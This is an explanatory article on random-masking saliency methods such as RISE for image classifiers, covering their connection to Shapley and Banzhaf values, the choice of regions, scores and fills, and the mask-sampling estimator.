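# Random masking for image saliency, and its link to Shapley and Banzhaf values

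## An image classifier as a cooperative game

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.80 for "dog" and 0.05 for "wolf". A saliency map gives each part of the image a number that represents how much that part mattered to one of those scores, and the numbers are usually drawn as colours. People who build or audit classifiers use these maps to check, for example, whether a model that correctly labels dogs is responding to the dog or to the lawn under it.

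Random masking is one way to make a saliency map. The user hides random parts of the image, records the model's score, repeats this many times, and credits the parts that were visible when the score was high. The best-known method of this kind is RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which averages random masks weighted by the model's scores. Its designers did not start from game theory, but their procedure is closely related to methods in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what players can achieve together and how to credit each of them.

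### Why hide parts of an image

One way to find out whether something matters is to remove it and see what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) connect this idea with John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two cases that are alike except for one factor. They count 26 published explanation methods based on removal, including RISE. The methods differ in how they remove parts of the input, which model behaviour they examine, and how they reduce the results to one number per part.

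The main alternative to hiding parts of the image is to use gradients. A gradient measures how the score responds to an infinitesimal change in each pixel, so it describes the effect of making a dog's ear very slightly brighter rather than the effect of removing the ear. Computing gradients also requires access to the inside of the network, while hiding parts of the image requires only running the model and reading the score.

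The simplest version hides one part at a time and records how much the score drops. This works badly when parts are redundant. If a photograph shows two dogs, hiding either one may leave the "dog" score almost unchanged, so both dogs get an attribution near zero. Covert and colleagues raise the same objection for groups of correlated features, which can get near-zero attributions although they matter a great deal together. The remedy is to hide several parts at once, in many combinations. The user then needs a rule for turning the resulting scores into one number per part. Game theorists have been comparing such rules since the 1950s.

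### Regions, coalitions and scores

A *region* is a part of the image, such as a grid cell, that the user shows or hides as a unit. Regions are the players of the game, and n is their number. A *coalition* S is the set of regions left visible in one masked image. The *value function* v(S) is the model's score for the chosen class when only the regions in S are visible. The *marginal contribution* of region i to a coalition S that does not contain it is the change in score when i joins:

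v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Game theorists usually assume that the empty coalition is worth zero. A classifier may give a completely hidden image a non-zero score, in which case one uses differences from that score. Adding a region can also lower the score, so games that describe a model need not be monotone. *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to these methods by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), allows for this.

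An invented game illustrates the definitions. The image is a photograph of a dog on a lawn, cut into three regions: the head (H), the body (B) and the grass (G). The eight coalitions have the following "dog" scores.

| Visible regions | Score v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| H | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 |
| G | 0.30 |
| H, B | 0.90 |
| H, G | 0.60 |
| B, G | 0.40 |
| H, B, G | 0.80 |

The head adds 0.40 to an empty image. It adds 0.70 if the body is already visible, 0.30 if the grass is, and 0.40 if both are. The grass behaves less simply. On its own it scores 0.30, perhaps because many of the dogs in the training images stood on lawns, but once the whole dog is visible, adding the grass takes the score down from 0.90 to 0.80. Sorting the marginal contributions by the size of the coalition that the region joins, and averaging within each size, gives this table:

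| Region | Joining 0 others | Joining 1 other | Joining 2 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Hiding one region at a time from the full image uses only the last column, which would make the grass appear purely harmful. Showing one region at a time uses only the first column, where the grass has a higher value than the body. The values below combine all three columns, with different weights.

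### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has become a central concept in cooperative game theory. Its author later described it, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The phrase "at random" leaves room for more than one reading. In Shapley's, the players arrive one by one, in an order drawn at random, and each receives whatever it adds on arrival. Three regions can arrive in six orders:

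| Order of arrival | H adds | B adds | G adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, B, G | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| H, G, B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B, H, G | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| B, G, H | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| G, H, B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| G, B, H | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.80 |

The last row holds the Shapley values. Going through every order soon becomes impossible, but many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, so one can collect them. With s for the number of regions in S, the formula is

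Shapley value of i = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S arrive before i. In a random order region i is equally likely to come first, second or last, so every coalition size gets the same total weight. The Shapley value is therefore the plain average of a row in the table of marginal contributions: for the head, (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.433.

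Every order in the table adds up to 0.80 because each one goes from the empty image to the full one, so the attributions also add up to 0.80. Game theorists call this property *efficiency*, meaning that the attributions sum to v(all regions) − v(no regions). In a saliency map, the numbers therefore divide up the whole score, with nothing left over or counted twice.

### The Banzhaf value

The other reading of "at random" makes every coalition equally likely, whatever its size. It is as if one tossed a fair coin for each of the other regions to decide whether it is visible. There are 2^(n−1) coalitions without region i, so

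Banzhaf value of i = [ 1 / 2^(n−1) ] × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

For the head, this is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45. The body gets 0.25 and the grass 0.15. Each region can join four coalitions, two of which contain exactly one other region, so the middle column of the table counts for half of the result and the outer columns for a quarter each.

This value comes from the study of voting. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to the British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Penrose's work was largely forgotten, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of it in 1965, after the Supreme Court had ruled that votes should count as equally as possible. Banzhaf counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could alter the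 outcome by changing his own vote, and compared legislators by the ratio of their counts. In a later article, *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, he referred to the fraction of all combinations in which a legislator could do this. That fraction is the Banzhaf value of a game in which v is 1 when a motion passes and 0 when it fails, because the marginal contribution of a "yes" vote is then 1 if it decides the outcome and 0 otherwise.

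The Banzhaf values of the dog picture sum to 0.85, although the full image scores only 0.80. The extra 0.05 comes from the weight each coalition's score receives when the Banzhaf formula is summed over all regions. The scores of the three single regions, 0.90 in total, have a weight of −1/4. The scores of the three pairs, 1.90 in total, have a weight of +1/4, and the score of the full image has a weight of 3/4. The sum is therefore 0.60 + 0.475 − 0.225 = 0.85. In the same sum for Shapley values, the single regions and the pairs have a weight of zero, so only the scores of the full and the empty image remain.

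Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to measure. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a voter's influence over an outcome from a voter's expected share of a fixed prize. Only the shares have to add up to a fixed total. In their view, treating influence as a quantity to be divided caused decades of confusion. A common mistake was to rescale the Banzhaf values to sum to 1 and then compare them across voting rules. In one of their examples, a voter decides the outcome in 1/4 of the combinations under the first rule and 3/8 under the second, but the voter's rescaled value falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Rescaling two saliency maps to the same total and then comparing a region between them carries the same risk.

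The Banzhaf value also has an additive property, called *2-efficiency*. If two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. Suppose the head and the body become a single region, "dog". It adds 0.90 to the empty image and 0.50 to the grass, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 0.70, which equals the sum of the two regions' separate values, 0.45 and 0.25. Its Shapley value in the new two-player game is also 0.70, but the separate Shapley values of the head and the body add up to only 0.667, so merging the regions changes their total Shapley value.

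The *weighted Banzhaf value* replaces the fair coin with a biased one. Each other region is visible independently with probability p, called the keep probability when one draws masks this way:

Weighted Banzhaf value of i = Σ p^s (1 − p)^(n − 1 − s) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

When p = 0.5, every coalition has the same weight and the formula gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. A higher p gives more weight to large coalitions, in which most of the image is visible.

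### Semivalues and their properties

All of these formulas have the same shape. They average marginal contributions, and the weight of each contribution depends only on the size of the coalition that the region joins. An average of this kind is a *semivalue*:

Semivalue of i = Σ w(s) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weights w(s) must be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all coalitions without i. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981) derived the same family of rules by dropping efficiency from the axioms that single out the Shapley value. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, restates their result that the semivalues are exactly the rules that satisfy linearity, anonymity, positivity and the dummy axiom.

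In terms of images, these properties come to the following.

- *Linearity*: if one score is the sum of two others, its map is the sum of their maps, and doubling a score doubles its map.
- *Symmetry*: two regions that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same attribution. Anonymity is the closely related demand that renaming the regions changes nothing.
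- *Null player*: a region that never changes the score, whatever else is visible, receives zero. The dummy axiom is slightly broader. A region that always adds the same amount receives that amount.
- *Positivity*: if no region ever lowers the score, no attribution is negative.

| Rule | Weight of a coalition of size s | Efficiency | Symmetry, null player, linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | s! (n − s − 1)! / n! | yes | yes |
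| Banzhaf value | 1 / 2^(n−1) | not in general | yes |
| Weighted Banzhaf value | p^s (1 − p)^(n−1−s) | not in general | yes |
| Hiding one region at a time | 1 if s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | not in general | yes |

The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency in every game. In the sum of all attributions, the score of a coalition with t regions appears t times with a plus sign and weight w(t − 1), once for each member that could have joined last. It appears n − t times with a minus sign and weight w(t), once for each region that could still join. Efficiency requires these terms to cancel for every coalition except the full and the empty one, so t × w(t − 1) = (n − t) × w(t) for every t from 1 to n − 1. Together with the condition that the weights sum to 1, these equations determine all the weights and give Shapley's formula.

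### From games to explanations of models

By 2001, statisticians were using Shapley values to rank the inputs of a regression. Those early methods trained a separate model for every subset of inputs, which is infeasible for a large network. In 2010, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions of one trained model, filling in the missing inputs with random values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized the approach with a version called SHAP.

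Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that approximate the model's score by a constant plus one number for each visible region. They required three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the constant and all the numbers add up to the score of the full image. *Missingness* means that an input absent from the original image gets zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a region's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, the region's number does not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three properties, and Lundberg and Lee concluded that methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

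This theorem gives less reason to reject the Banzhaf value than it may seem to. The Banzhaf value satisfies consistency, as every semivalue does, because an average with non-negative weights cannot fall when none of its terms falls. It lacks local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency. A user needs local accuracy to report that the head accounts for 0.433 of a score of 0.80, but may not need it just to find which region matters most. In the dog picture, both values rank the head first, the body second and the grass last. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value as the most complete explanation, but grant that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use.

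A positive Shapley or Banzhaf value does not guarantee that removing a region will lower the score. The grass has a Shapley value of 0.133 and a Banzhaf value of 0.15, yet removing it from the full photograph raises the score. Naudot and colleagues use the term *counterfactuality* for the requirement that an attribution be positive if removing that region alone lowers the score and negative if removing it raises the score. They show that neither value meets this requirement in general.

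An attribution of zero is also ambiguous. Naudot and colleagues give a three-player game in which any one or two players score 1, while the empty coalition and the full coalition score 0. Each player raises the score by 1 when joining the empty coalition, leaves it unchanged when joining one other player, and lowers it by 1 when joining the other two. These contributions average to zero under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, although no player is a null player.

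With four or more regions, two models can combine the regions differently and still get the same map from every semivalue. Take an image with four regions, a, b, c and d, in which each region adds 0.2 to the score. Now change the model so that a and b together score 0.5 instead of 0.4, as do c and d, while a and c together score only 0.3, as do b and d. All other coalitions keep their scores. Each region's average marginal contribution is still 0.2 at every coalition size, so the maps are identical. The construction follows an example by Fried, who also explains that it takes at least four players because, with three, the semivalues taken together determine the whole game. For n players, they fix n² − n + 1 of the 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers that define a game. That is 13 of 15 for four regions, and 2,353 of roughly 563 trillion for an image cut into a seven-by-seven grid.

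## Choosing the regions, the score and the fill for hidden pixels

The eight scores in the dog example were given. For a real photograph, the user has to make three choices before computing v(S): how to divide the image into regions, which model output to use as the score, and what to put in place of the hidden pixels (the *fill*). These choices define the game, and an attribution is correct only for that game. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, note that one prediction therefore has many sets of Shapley values, even though Shapley's axioms single out one formula.

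### Regions

If each region is a single pixel, the smallest possible, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 players. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced the method, advises against this because having more possible masks means that a good estimate needs more samples. Switching pixels off independently can also have adversarial effects, according to the paper, where slight changes in pixel values cause large swings in the score.

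RISE starts from a coarse grid instead. In the experiments with ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the grid was seven by seven, which gives 49 players, each 32 pixels wide. RISE enlarges and shifts its masks to smooth the map, but a cell that covers both a dog's ear and the lawn behind it still cannot separate the two. Halving the cell width recovers detail but raises the number of players to 196. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) tried grids from three by three to seven by seven on two photographs, from the classes Yorkshire terrier and pug. The finer grids gave more clearly separated peaks on the individual dogs.

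A *vision transformer* is a network that cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a *token*, a list of numbers. The same image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the patches serve as regions, the user can drop the tokens of hidden patches from the input and needs no fill.

*Superpixels* are groups of adjacent pixels that a segmentation algorithm joins, usually because they look alike. They partly follow the outlines of objects, so a few dozen may separate a dog from a lawn where a grid with the same number of cells would mix them. But the saliency map then depends on the segmentation. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) mention this lack of robustness in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* when they explain why they built on RISE. The outline of a hidden superpixel can also reveal what was there, since a dog-shaped grey patch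 still looks like a dog.

How much the segmentation matters depends on the comparison. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) reports that segmentation and smoothing affect the quality of a map more than the choice among methods that hide parts of the image does. Blücher and colleagues looked at the model's scores instead of the maps, and found that the shape of the superpixels affected the scores less than their number did, and far less than the fill.

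### Probability or logit

A classifier computes an unbounded number called a *logit* for each class, then converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability as the score. It is easy to read, but near 0 and 1 it barely changes even when the logit changes a lot.

Suppose a model classifies images as "dog" or "no dog", and the probability of "dog" is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single logit. Suppose also that a photograph shows two dogs, each of which adds 6 to z.

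| Visible | Logit | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| neither dog | −3 | 0.047 |
| one dog | 3 | 0.953 |
| both dogs | 9 | 0.9999 |

Each dog adds 6 to the logit, whatever else is visible. It adds 0.905 to the probability when the image is otherwise empty, but only 0.047 when the other dog is already visible. With probability as the score, each dog's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0.476, the average of these two increases. A rule that gives more weight to large coalitions produces a lower value, because the probability is already saturated there. Hiding the dogs one at a time again makes each look unimportant, here entirely because the score is a probability rather than a logit.

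Brunke and colleagues found an example of this in a photograph of several goldfish. With half of the grid cells visible, RISE gave three different maps in three independent runs of 32,768 masks each. They suggest this may be because nearly every masked image still showed at least one fish, so the score was always high. The runs agreed when only a tenth of the cells were visible.

Logits have the opposite weakness, because they magnify changes among tiny probabilities. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the logit as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, although the model rejects the class at both 0.001 and 0.01. With more than two classes, the logit of "dog" also doesn't account for the other classes. If hiding a region makes "wolf" less likely, the probability of "dog" goes up, but its logit may stay the same.

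Researchers also use scores that lie between the two. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), in part of *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. This equals the logit in the two-class example and takes all the other classes into account when there are more. Blücher and colleagues compute Shapley values from log p, which stretches out low probabilities but is still nearly flat close to 1. Some methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue use the model's loss, a measure of its error, and so credit a region for making the prediction more accurate rather than more confident.

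### Scores for captions and faces

The score v(S) can be any single number that the model returns for a masked image, so it does not require a class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a captioning model, which describes an image word by word. The score is the probability of the next word, given the words so far. For a caption that begins "a dog on a", v(S) could be the probability that the next word is "lawn" when only the regions in S are visible. The earlier words stay fixed and are not players. Each word of the caption has its own game and its own map. If the earlier words already make "lawn" likely, v(no regions) is high, and showing regions can raise it only a little.

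A face recognition system converts the face in each of two photographs into a vector of features and reports a match if the similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) adapts RISE to this task as S-RISE. Its score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

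S-RISE hides parts of one photograph, leaves the other intact and records the similarity between the two for each mask. It then swaps the photographs and repeats the process, so every pair gets two maps. By default it uses 1,000 masks, which are made of smooth spots at random places instead of grid cells. Lu and Ebrahimi tested the method on ArcFace, a face recognition model.

Lu and Ebrahimi apply it to two photographs of the same person, and then to the first of these with a photograph of someone else. An earlier definition combined these comparisons and looked for regions that make the first face similar to the matching face and dissimilar to the stranger's. They object that the regions most similar in the matching pair need not be the least similar in the other pair, and that a recognition system judges each pair separately.

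### Fills and what they leave behind

Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means overwriting it. With a mask m that is 1 for visible and 0 for hidden pixels, the model receives

masked image = m × original + (1 − m) × fill

The simplest fill is a constant colour. For RISE, accounts of that colour differ. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video models, lists RISE among the methods that fill with black, and Hatakeyama and colleagues also describe it this way. Brunke and colleagues show that the fill is a different colour when the mask multiplies an image that has already gone through preprocessing. Preprocessing usually subtracts the average colour of the training images, μ, and often divides by the standard deviation, σ:

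normalised pixel = (pixel − μ) / σ

A normalised value of 0 therefore corresponds to a pixel equal to μ. For ImageNet, the collection of photographs most often used to train such classifiers, μ is a medium grey, about 124, 116 and 104 for red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Two programs that both "set hidden pixels to zero" can define different games, because multiplying by the mask before preprocessing gives black regions, while multiplying afterwards gives grey ones.

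A constant fill adds edges and shapes that were not in the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval visible area on a plain background "balloon" with high probability. Ren and colleagues point out that adjacent black regions can form a line. When the fill systematically pushes the model towards particular classes, the effect is called *missingness bias*. Blücher and colleagues mention "checkerboard" as one such class. When hiding a region lowers the score, the marginal contribution mixes the effect of losing the region's content with the effect of the strange image that results.

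Some models handle masked images better than others. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. One was trained with extensive data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. It still recognised heavily masked photographs with confidence, apparently because it had learned to ignore constant patches, while the standard version failed. How natural a masked image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how a given model will respond.

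A transformer that drops the tokens of hidden patches needs no fill colour. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) repeated its experiments using the data set's average colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for each pixel. None of these changes affected the transformers, because their input contained no filled pixels.

Blurring the hidden regions avoids sharp edges but leaves information behind. *IBO* (2024), a study of explanations for tissue images, describes blurred features as obscured rather than removed. Brunke and colleagues report that Gaussian blurs with standard deviations of 3 and 5 pixels, both used in earlier work, can leave the probability of the original class well above zero even when the whole image is blurred. They chose 10 pixels, which brought the probability down to about zero.

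Filling each superpixel with its own average colour has a similar fault. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this fill with white, black, four other fixed colours and random colours. The average colours hid the least from the classifier, and they hid even less when the image was divided into more superpixels, since a small superpixel is already nearly uniform.

Other fills use real or realistic content, either by copying the corresponding pixels from a random training image or by reconstructing the hidden pixels from their surroundings, which is called *inpainting*. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes an inpainting method that needs little computation. It treats each hidden pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, solves the resulting equations for all hidden pixels at once, and adds noise. A diffusion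 model, the type of model behind many image generators, gives more convincing results but needs much more computation.

A generated fill also changes what the attribution measures. With a grey fill, it measures what a region adds compared with a grey patch, whereas with a generated fill it measures what the region adds beyond what one could guess from the visible parts. For example, if a program uses a dog's visible body to paint in a plausible head, the score barely falls, and the head gets little credit.

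The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says there is no agreement on the best way to erase information from an image. It describes inpainting and blurring as good candidates, but warns that the choice of inpainter or blur can cause new problems.

### Experiments that vary the fill

Brunke and colleagues reran RISE on ResNet-50, changing only the fill between black, grey, white, a blurred copy of the image and zero after preprocessing. They drew 16,384 masks for each map and left out images for which repeated runs disagreed, so that differences between maps would not come from sampling. In one photograph, the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In a photograph of a bird, the map was centred on the left wing with one fill and on the feet with another. The researchers concluded that methods of this kind are unreliable and should not be used in practice. However, their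 evidence on the fill consists of four example images, which show that a map can change completely but not how often it does.

Blücher and colleagues measured the fill's effect on the scores more systematically. They hid a growing number of randomly chosen superpixels, recorded the probability of the image's original class, and averaged it from nothing hidden to everything hidden. They did this with five fills: the average colour of the data set, a colour drawn from the image itself, pixels from a random training image, a simple inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. Changing the fill caused a typical spread of 0.188 in this average, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels.

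The diffusion model kept the scores highest. On a vision transformer, its results were close to those from dropping tokens, which Blücher and colleagues take as an argument for diffusion as a natural replacement. Pixels from random training images caused some of the steepest drops, probably because the pasted content contradicts the rest of the image. Constant colours did less harm with fewer, larger superpixels, while inpainting worked better with many small ones, because a small gap is easier to fill plausibly.

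A high average does not always mean that a fill is good, since a fill that lets the hidden object show through also keeps the score high. Blücher and colleagues therefore also compared Shapley values computed with different fills, for images cut into 25 superpixels. They removed the superpixels from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two score curves. A random ranking gives 0 on average, and higher is better. With simple inpainting in the test, Shapley values computed with the same inpainting reached 0.47 and those computed with the average colour reached 0.40. Changing the fill thus lowered the result by about 15%, but it was still above the 0.35 reached by the best method that does not hide parts of the image.

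Ren and colleagues asked whether a fill removes the combinations of regions that a model responds to. They measured these combinations with *Harsanyi dividends*, which isolate what a group of regions adds beyond all its smaller subgroups. In the dog picture, the dividend of the head and the body together is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.30. A good fill should leave few such effects in a masked image and create no new ones. The following ratio is the total size of the effects in masked images, minus the amount found in pure noise, divided by the total in the original images. A lower ratio is better.

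| Fill | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average over the data set | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Drawn to fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Of the conventional fills, the average colour was the best for digits and the worst for photographs, so users need to check their choice of fill on each new data set. These results come from 20 images per data set. The learned fill had an advantage because Ren and colleagues had trained it to reduce effects closely related to those in the ratio.

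An unsuitable fill can reverse the sign of an attribution. A simplified version of an example by Ren and colleagues has two inputs, p = 3 and q = 4, and the score (p − 2)(q − 3), which equals 1. If the fill is 2 for p and 3 for q, hiding either or both inputs brings the score to 0, and each input has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the fill is changed to 1 for both, the score is 2 with both inputs hidden, −2 with only p visible and −1 with only q visible. The Shapley values then become −1 for p and 0 for q.

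Two methods work with this dependence. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) tested RISE+, a version of RISE that corrects for unfamiliar masked images. On ImageNet, it lowered the deletion score from 0.411 to 0.354 for ResNet-50 and from 0.398 to 0.372 for a second network. A lower score is better because it means the model's confidence falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are removed. MC-RISE, by Hatakeyama and colleagues, makes the fill part of the explanation. It paints each hidden cell in a colour drawn from a fixed set and produces a separate map for each colour. For a stop sign, the maps show that the red of the outer part mattered far more than the other colours.

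### Stability under changes to the image and to the model

The fill also affects how much an attribution can change when the photograph or the model changes slightly. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives limits on this change for three types of fill. A *fixed* fill is the same for every image. A *marginal* fill takes the hidden pixels from random images, regardless of the visible part. A *conditional* fill draws them from content that would realistically accompany the visible part. For marginal and conditional fills, v(S) is the average score over all the draws.

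Suppose that the model's score never changes by more than L times the distance between two images:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

If we hide the same regions in two similar photographs, a fixed fill puts identical pixels into both. The filled photographs then differ only in their visible parts, so v(S) differs between them by at most L times the distance between those parts. The same limit holds for a marginal fill, because both photographs receive the same random draws.

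With a conditional fill, changing the visible pixels also changes the likely contents of the hidden ones. If the distribution of fills is held fixed, changing the visible pixels moves the score by at most L times the distance. The change in the distribution can add up to 2BM times the distance, where B is the largest absolute value the score can take and M limits how quickly the distribution changes with the visible pixels. The score therefore moves by at most L + 2BM times the distance. B is 1 for probabilities, but logits have no general bound. M is 0 if the hidden and visible pixels are independent, and it can be large if the visible pixels nearly determine the hidden ones, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph often do.

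When the model changes, the order is reversed and the conditional fill is more stable. Suppose a model f is replaced with another model f′. With a fixed or marginal fill, v(S) can change by as much as the largest difference between f and f′ on any possible input, including images full of grey squares, whereas with a conditional fill only the differences on realistic images count. Two models that agree on every realistic photograph therefore receive the same map under a conditional fill, but can receive very different maps under a fixed one. Earlier researchers had used this sensitivity to unrealistic inputs to build models that hide their reliance on sensitive features from explanation methods.

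A fixed or marginal fill may therefore suit someone who wants similar photographs to have similar maps, while a conditional fill may suit an auditor who suspects that a supplier has tuned a model to look harmless on masked images. Neither choice is guaranteed to work better, because the limits describe the worst case, and Lin and colleagues call them overly conservative in many cases. The limits also assume exact averages over the true distribution of hidden pixels, which a diffusion model can only approximate. A blurred fill fits none of the three types, because it is computed partly from the pixels it is supposed to hide.

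## Making a saliency map with RISE

Once the user has chosen the regions, the score and the fill, every coalition has a definite value. Even a seven-by-seven grid has far too many coalitions to evaluate every one, so RISE estimates an average of their values from a few thousand random masks.

### The estimator

Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the average score over the random masks that leave it visible:

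importance of λ = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here f is the model's score, I is the image and M is a random mask. M(λ) is 1 if the mask shows pixel λ and 0 if it hides it, and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel.

Read literally, the definition calls for a separate set of masks for each pixel. A short derivation removes that need. Written as a sum over all possible masks m, the definition is

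importance of λ = Σ f(I ⊙ m) × P[M = m | M(λ) = 1]

The conditional probability is the chance of drawing m and seeing λ, divided by the chance of seeing λ. The chance of drawing m and seeing λ is P[M = m] if m shows the pixel and zero if it doesn't, so it equals m(λ) × P[M = m]. The chance of seeing λ is the keep probability p. Therefore

importance of λ = (1 / p) × Σ f(I ⊙ m) × m(λ) × P[M = m]

The sum is now an ordinary average over all random masks, with no condition attached, so one set of N masks serves every pixel:

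importance of λ ≈ [ 1 / (pN) ] × Σ f(I ⊙ M_k) × M_k(λ), for k = 1 to N

In practice, the user multiplies each mask by its score, adds up the results and divides by pN. Some descriptions, including the one in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), leave out the division by p. The omission changes the map's scale but not the ranking of its pixels.

In the dog picture with p = 0.5, the exact mean score is 0.675 when the head is included, 0.575 when the body is included and 0.525 when the grass is included. Suppose the user draws only four masks, which show the head and body (score 0.90), the head and grass (0.60), the body alone (0.20) and the grass alone (0.30). The estimate for the head is (0.90 + 0.60) / (0.5 × 4) = 0.75. The body gets 0.55 and the grass 0.45, so the estimates are already in the right order but are off by up to 0.075.

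### Drawing the masks

For an image of H by W pixels and a grid of h by w cells, let C_H and C_W be H/h and W/w, rounded down. A 224-by-224 image with a seven-by-seven grid gives 32 for both. Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a small grid of h by w entries, setting each one independently to 1 with probability p and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to (h + 1)C_H by (w + 1)C_W pixels, here 256 by 256, by *bilinear interpolation*. This gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid entries.
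3. Cut out an area of H by W pixels at a random offset between 0 and C_H in one direction and between 0 and C_W in the other.

The enlarged grid is one cell size bigger than the image in both height and width, which leaves room for the shift. Seven cells now span 256 pixels, so each is about 37 pixels wide, and the cut-out is just over six cells wide.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

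```
total = 224 x 224 array of zeros
repeat N times:
    grid  = 7 x 7 array, each entry 1 with probability p, else 0
    large = grid enlarged to 256 x 256 by bilinear interpolation
    a, b  = random whole numbers from 0 to 32
    mask  = 224 x 224 part of large that starts at row a, column b
    score = model(image x mask), read off for the chosen class
    total = total + score x mask
map = total / (N x p)
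```

Interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked images and makes the final map smooth. The intuition, according to Hatakeyama and colleagues, is that importance comes in degrees and a pixel close to an important pixel is often important too. The random shift moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask so that the outline of the grid doesn't show up in the final map.

Interpolation also makes the masks non-binary. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE computes the "mean when included" only if we ignore interpolation. With interpolated masks, it computes a weighted mean, in which a pixel dimmed to half its brightness receives half the score as credit. The average mask value is still p at every pixel, so the divisor stays the same.

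A model may get nearly as much information from a half-dimmed pixel as from a fully visible one. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) dimmed 50 photographs evenly and recorded the brightness at which the correct class returned to first place. For 90% of the photographs, 40% of the original brightness was enough. The soft borders between cells therefore let through more of the image than p suggests.

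### The original settings

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 224 by 224 pixels | Standard input size of the networks |
| Grid | 7 by 7 | A small grid has fewer possible masks, so the estimate needs fewer samples |
| Keep probability | 0.5 | None given; it makes all grids equally likely |
| Number of masks | 4,000 for VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 | Chosen by experiment for each network |

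Petsiuk and colleagues do not explain why they use a seven-by-seven grid, or why ResNet-50 needs twice as many masks as VGG16, an older image classifier. Later users have mostly stayed close to these numbers. Xplique, a software library that includes RISE, defaults to 4,000 masks, a seven-by-seven grid and p = 0.5. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses 4,000 masks on an eight-by-eight grid.

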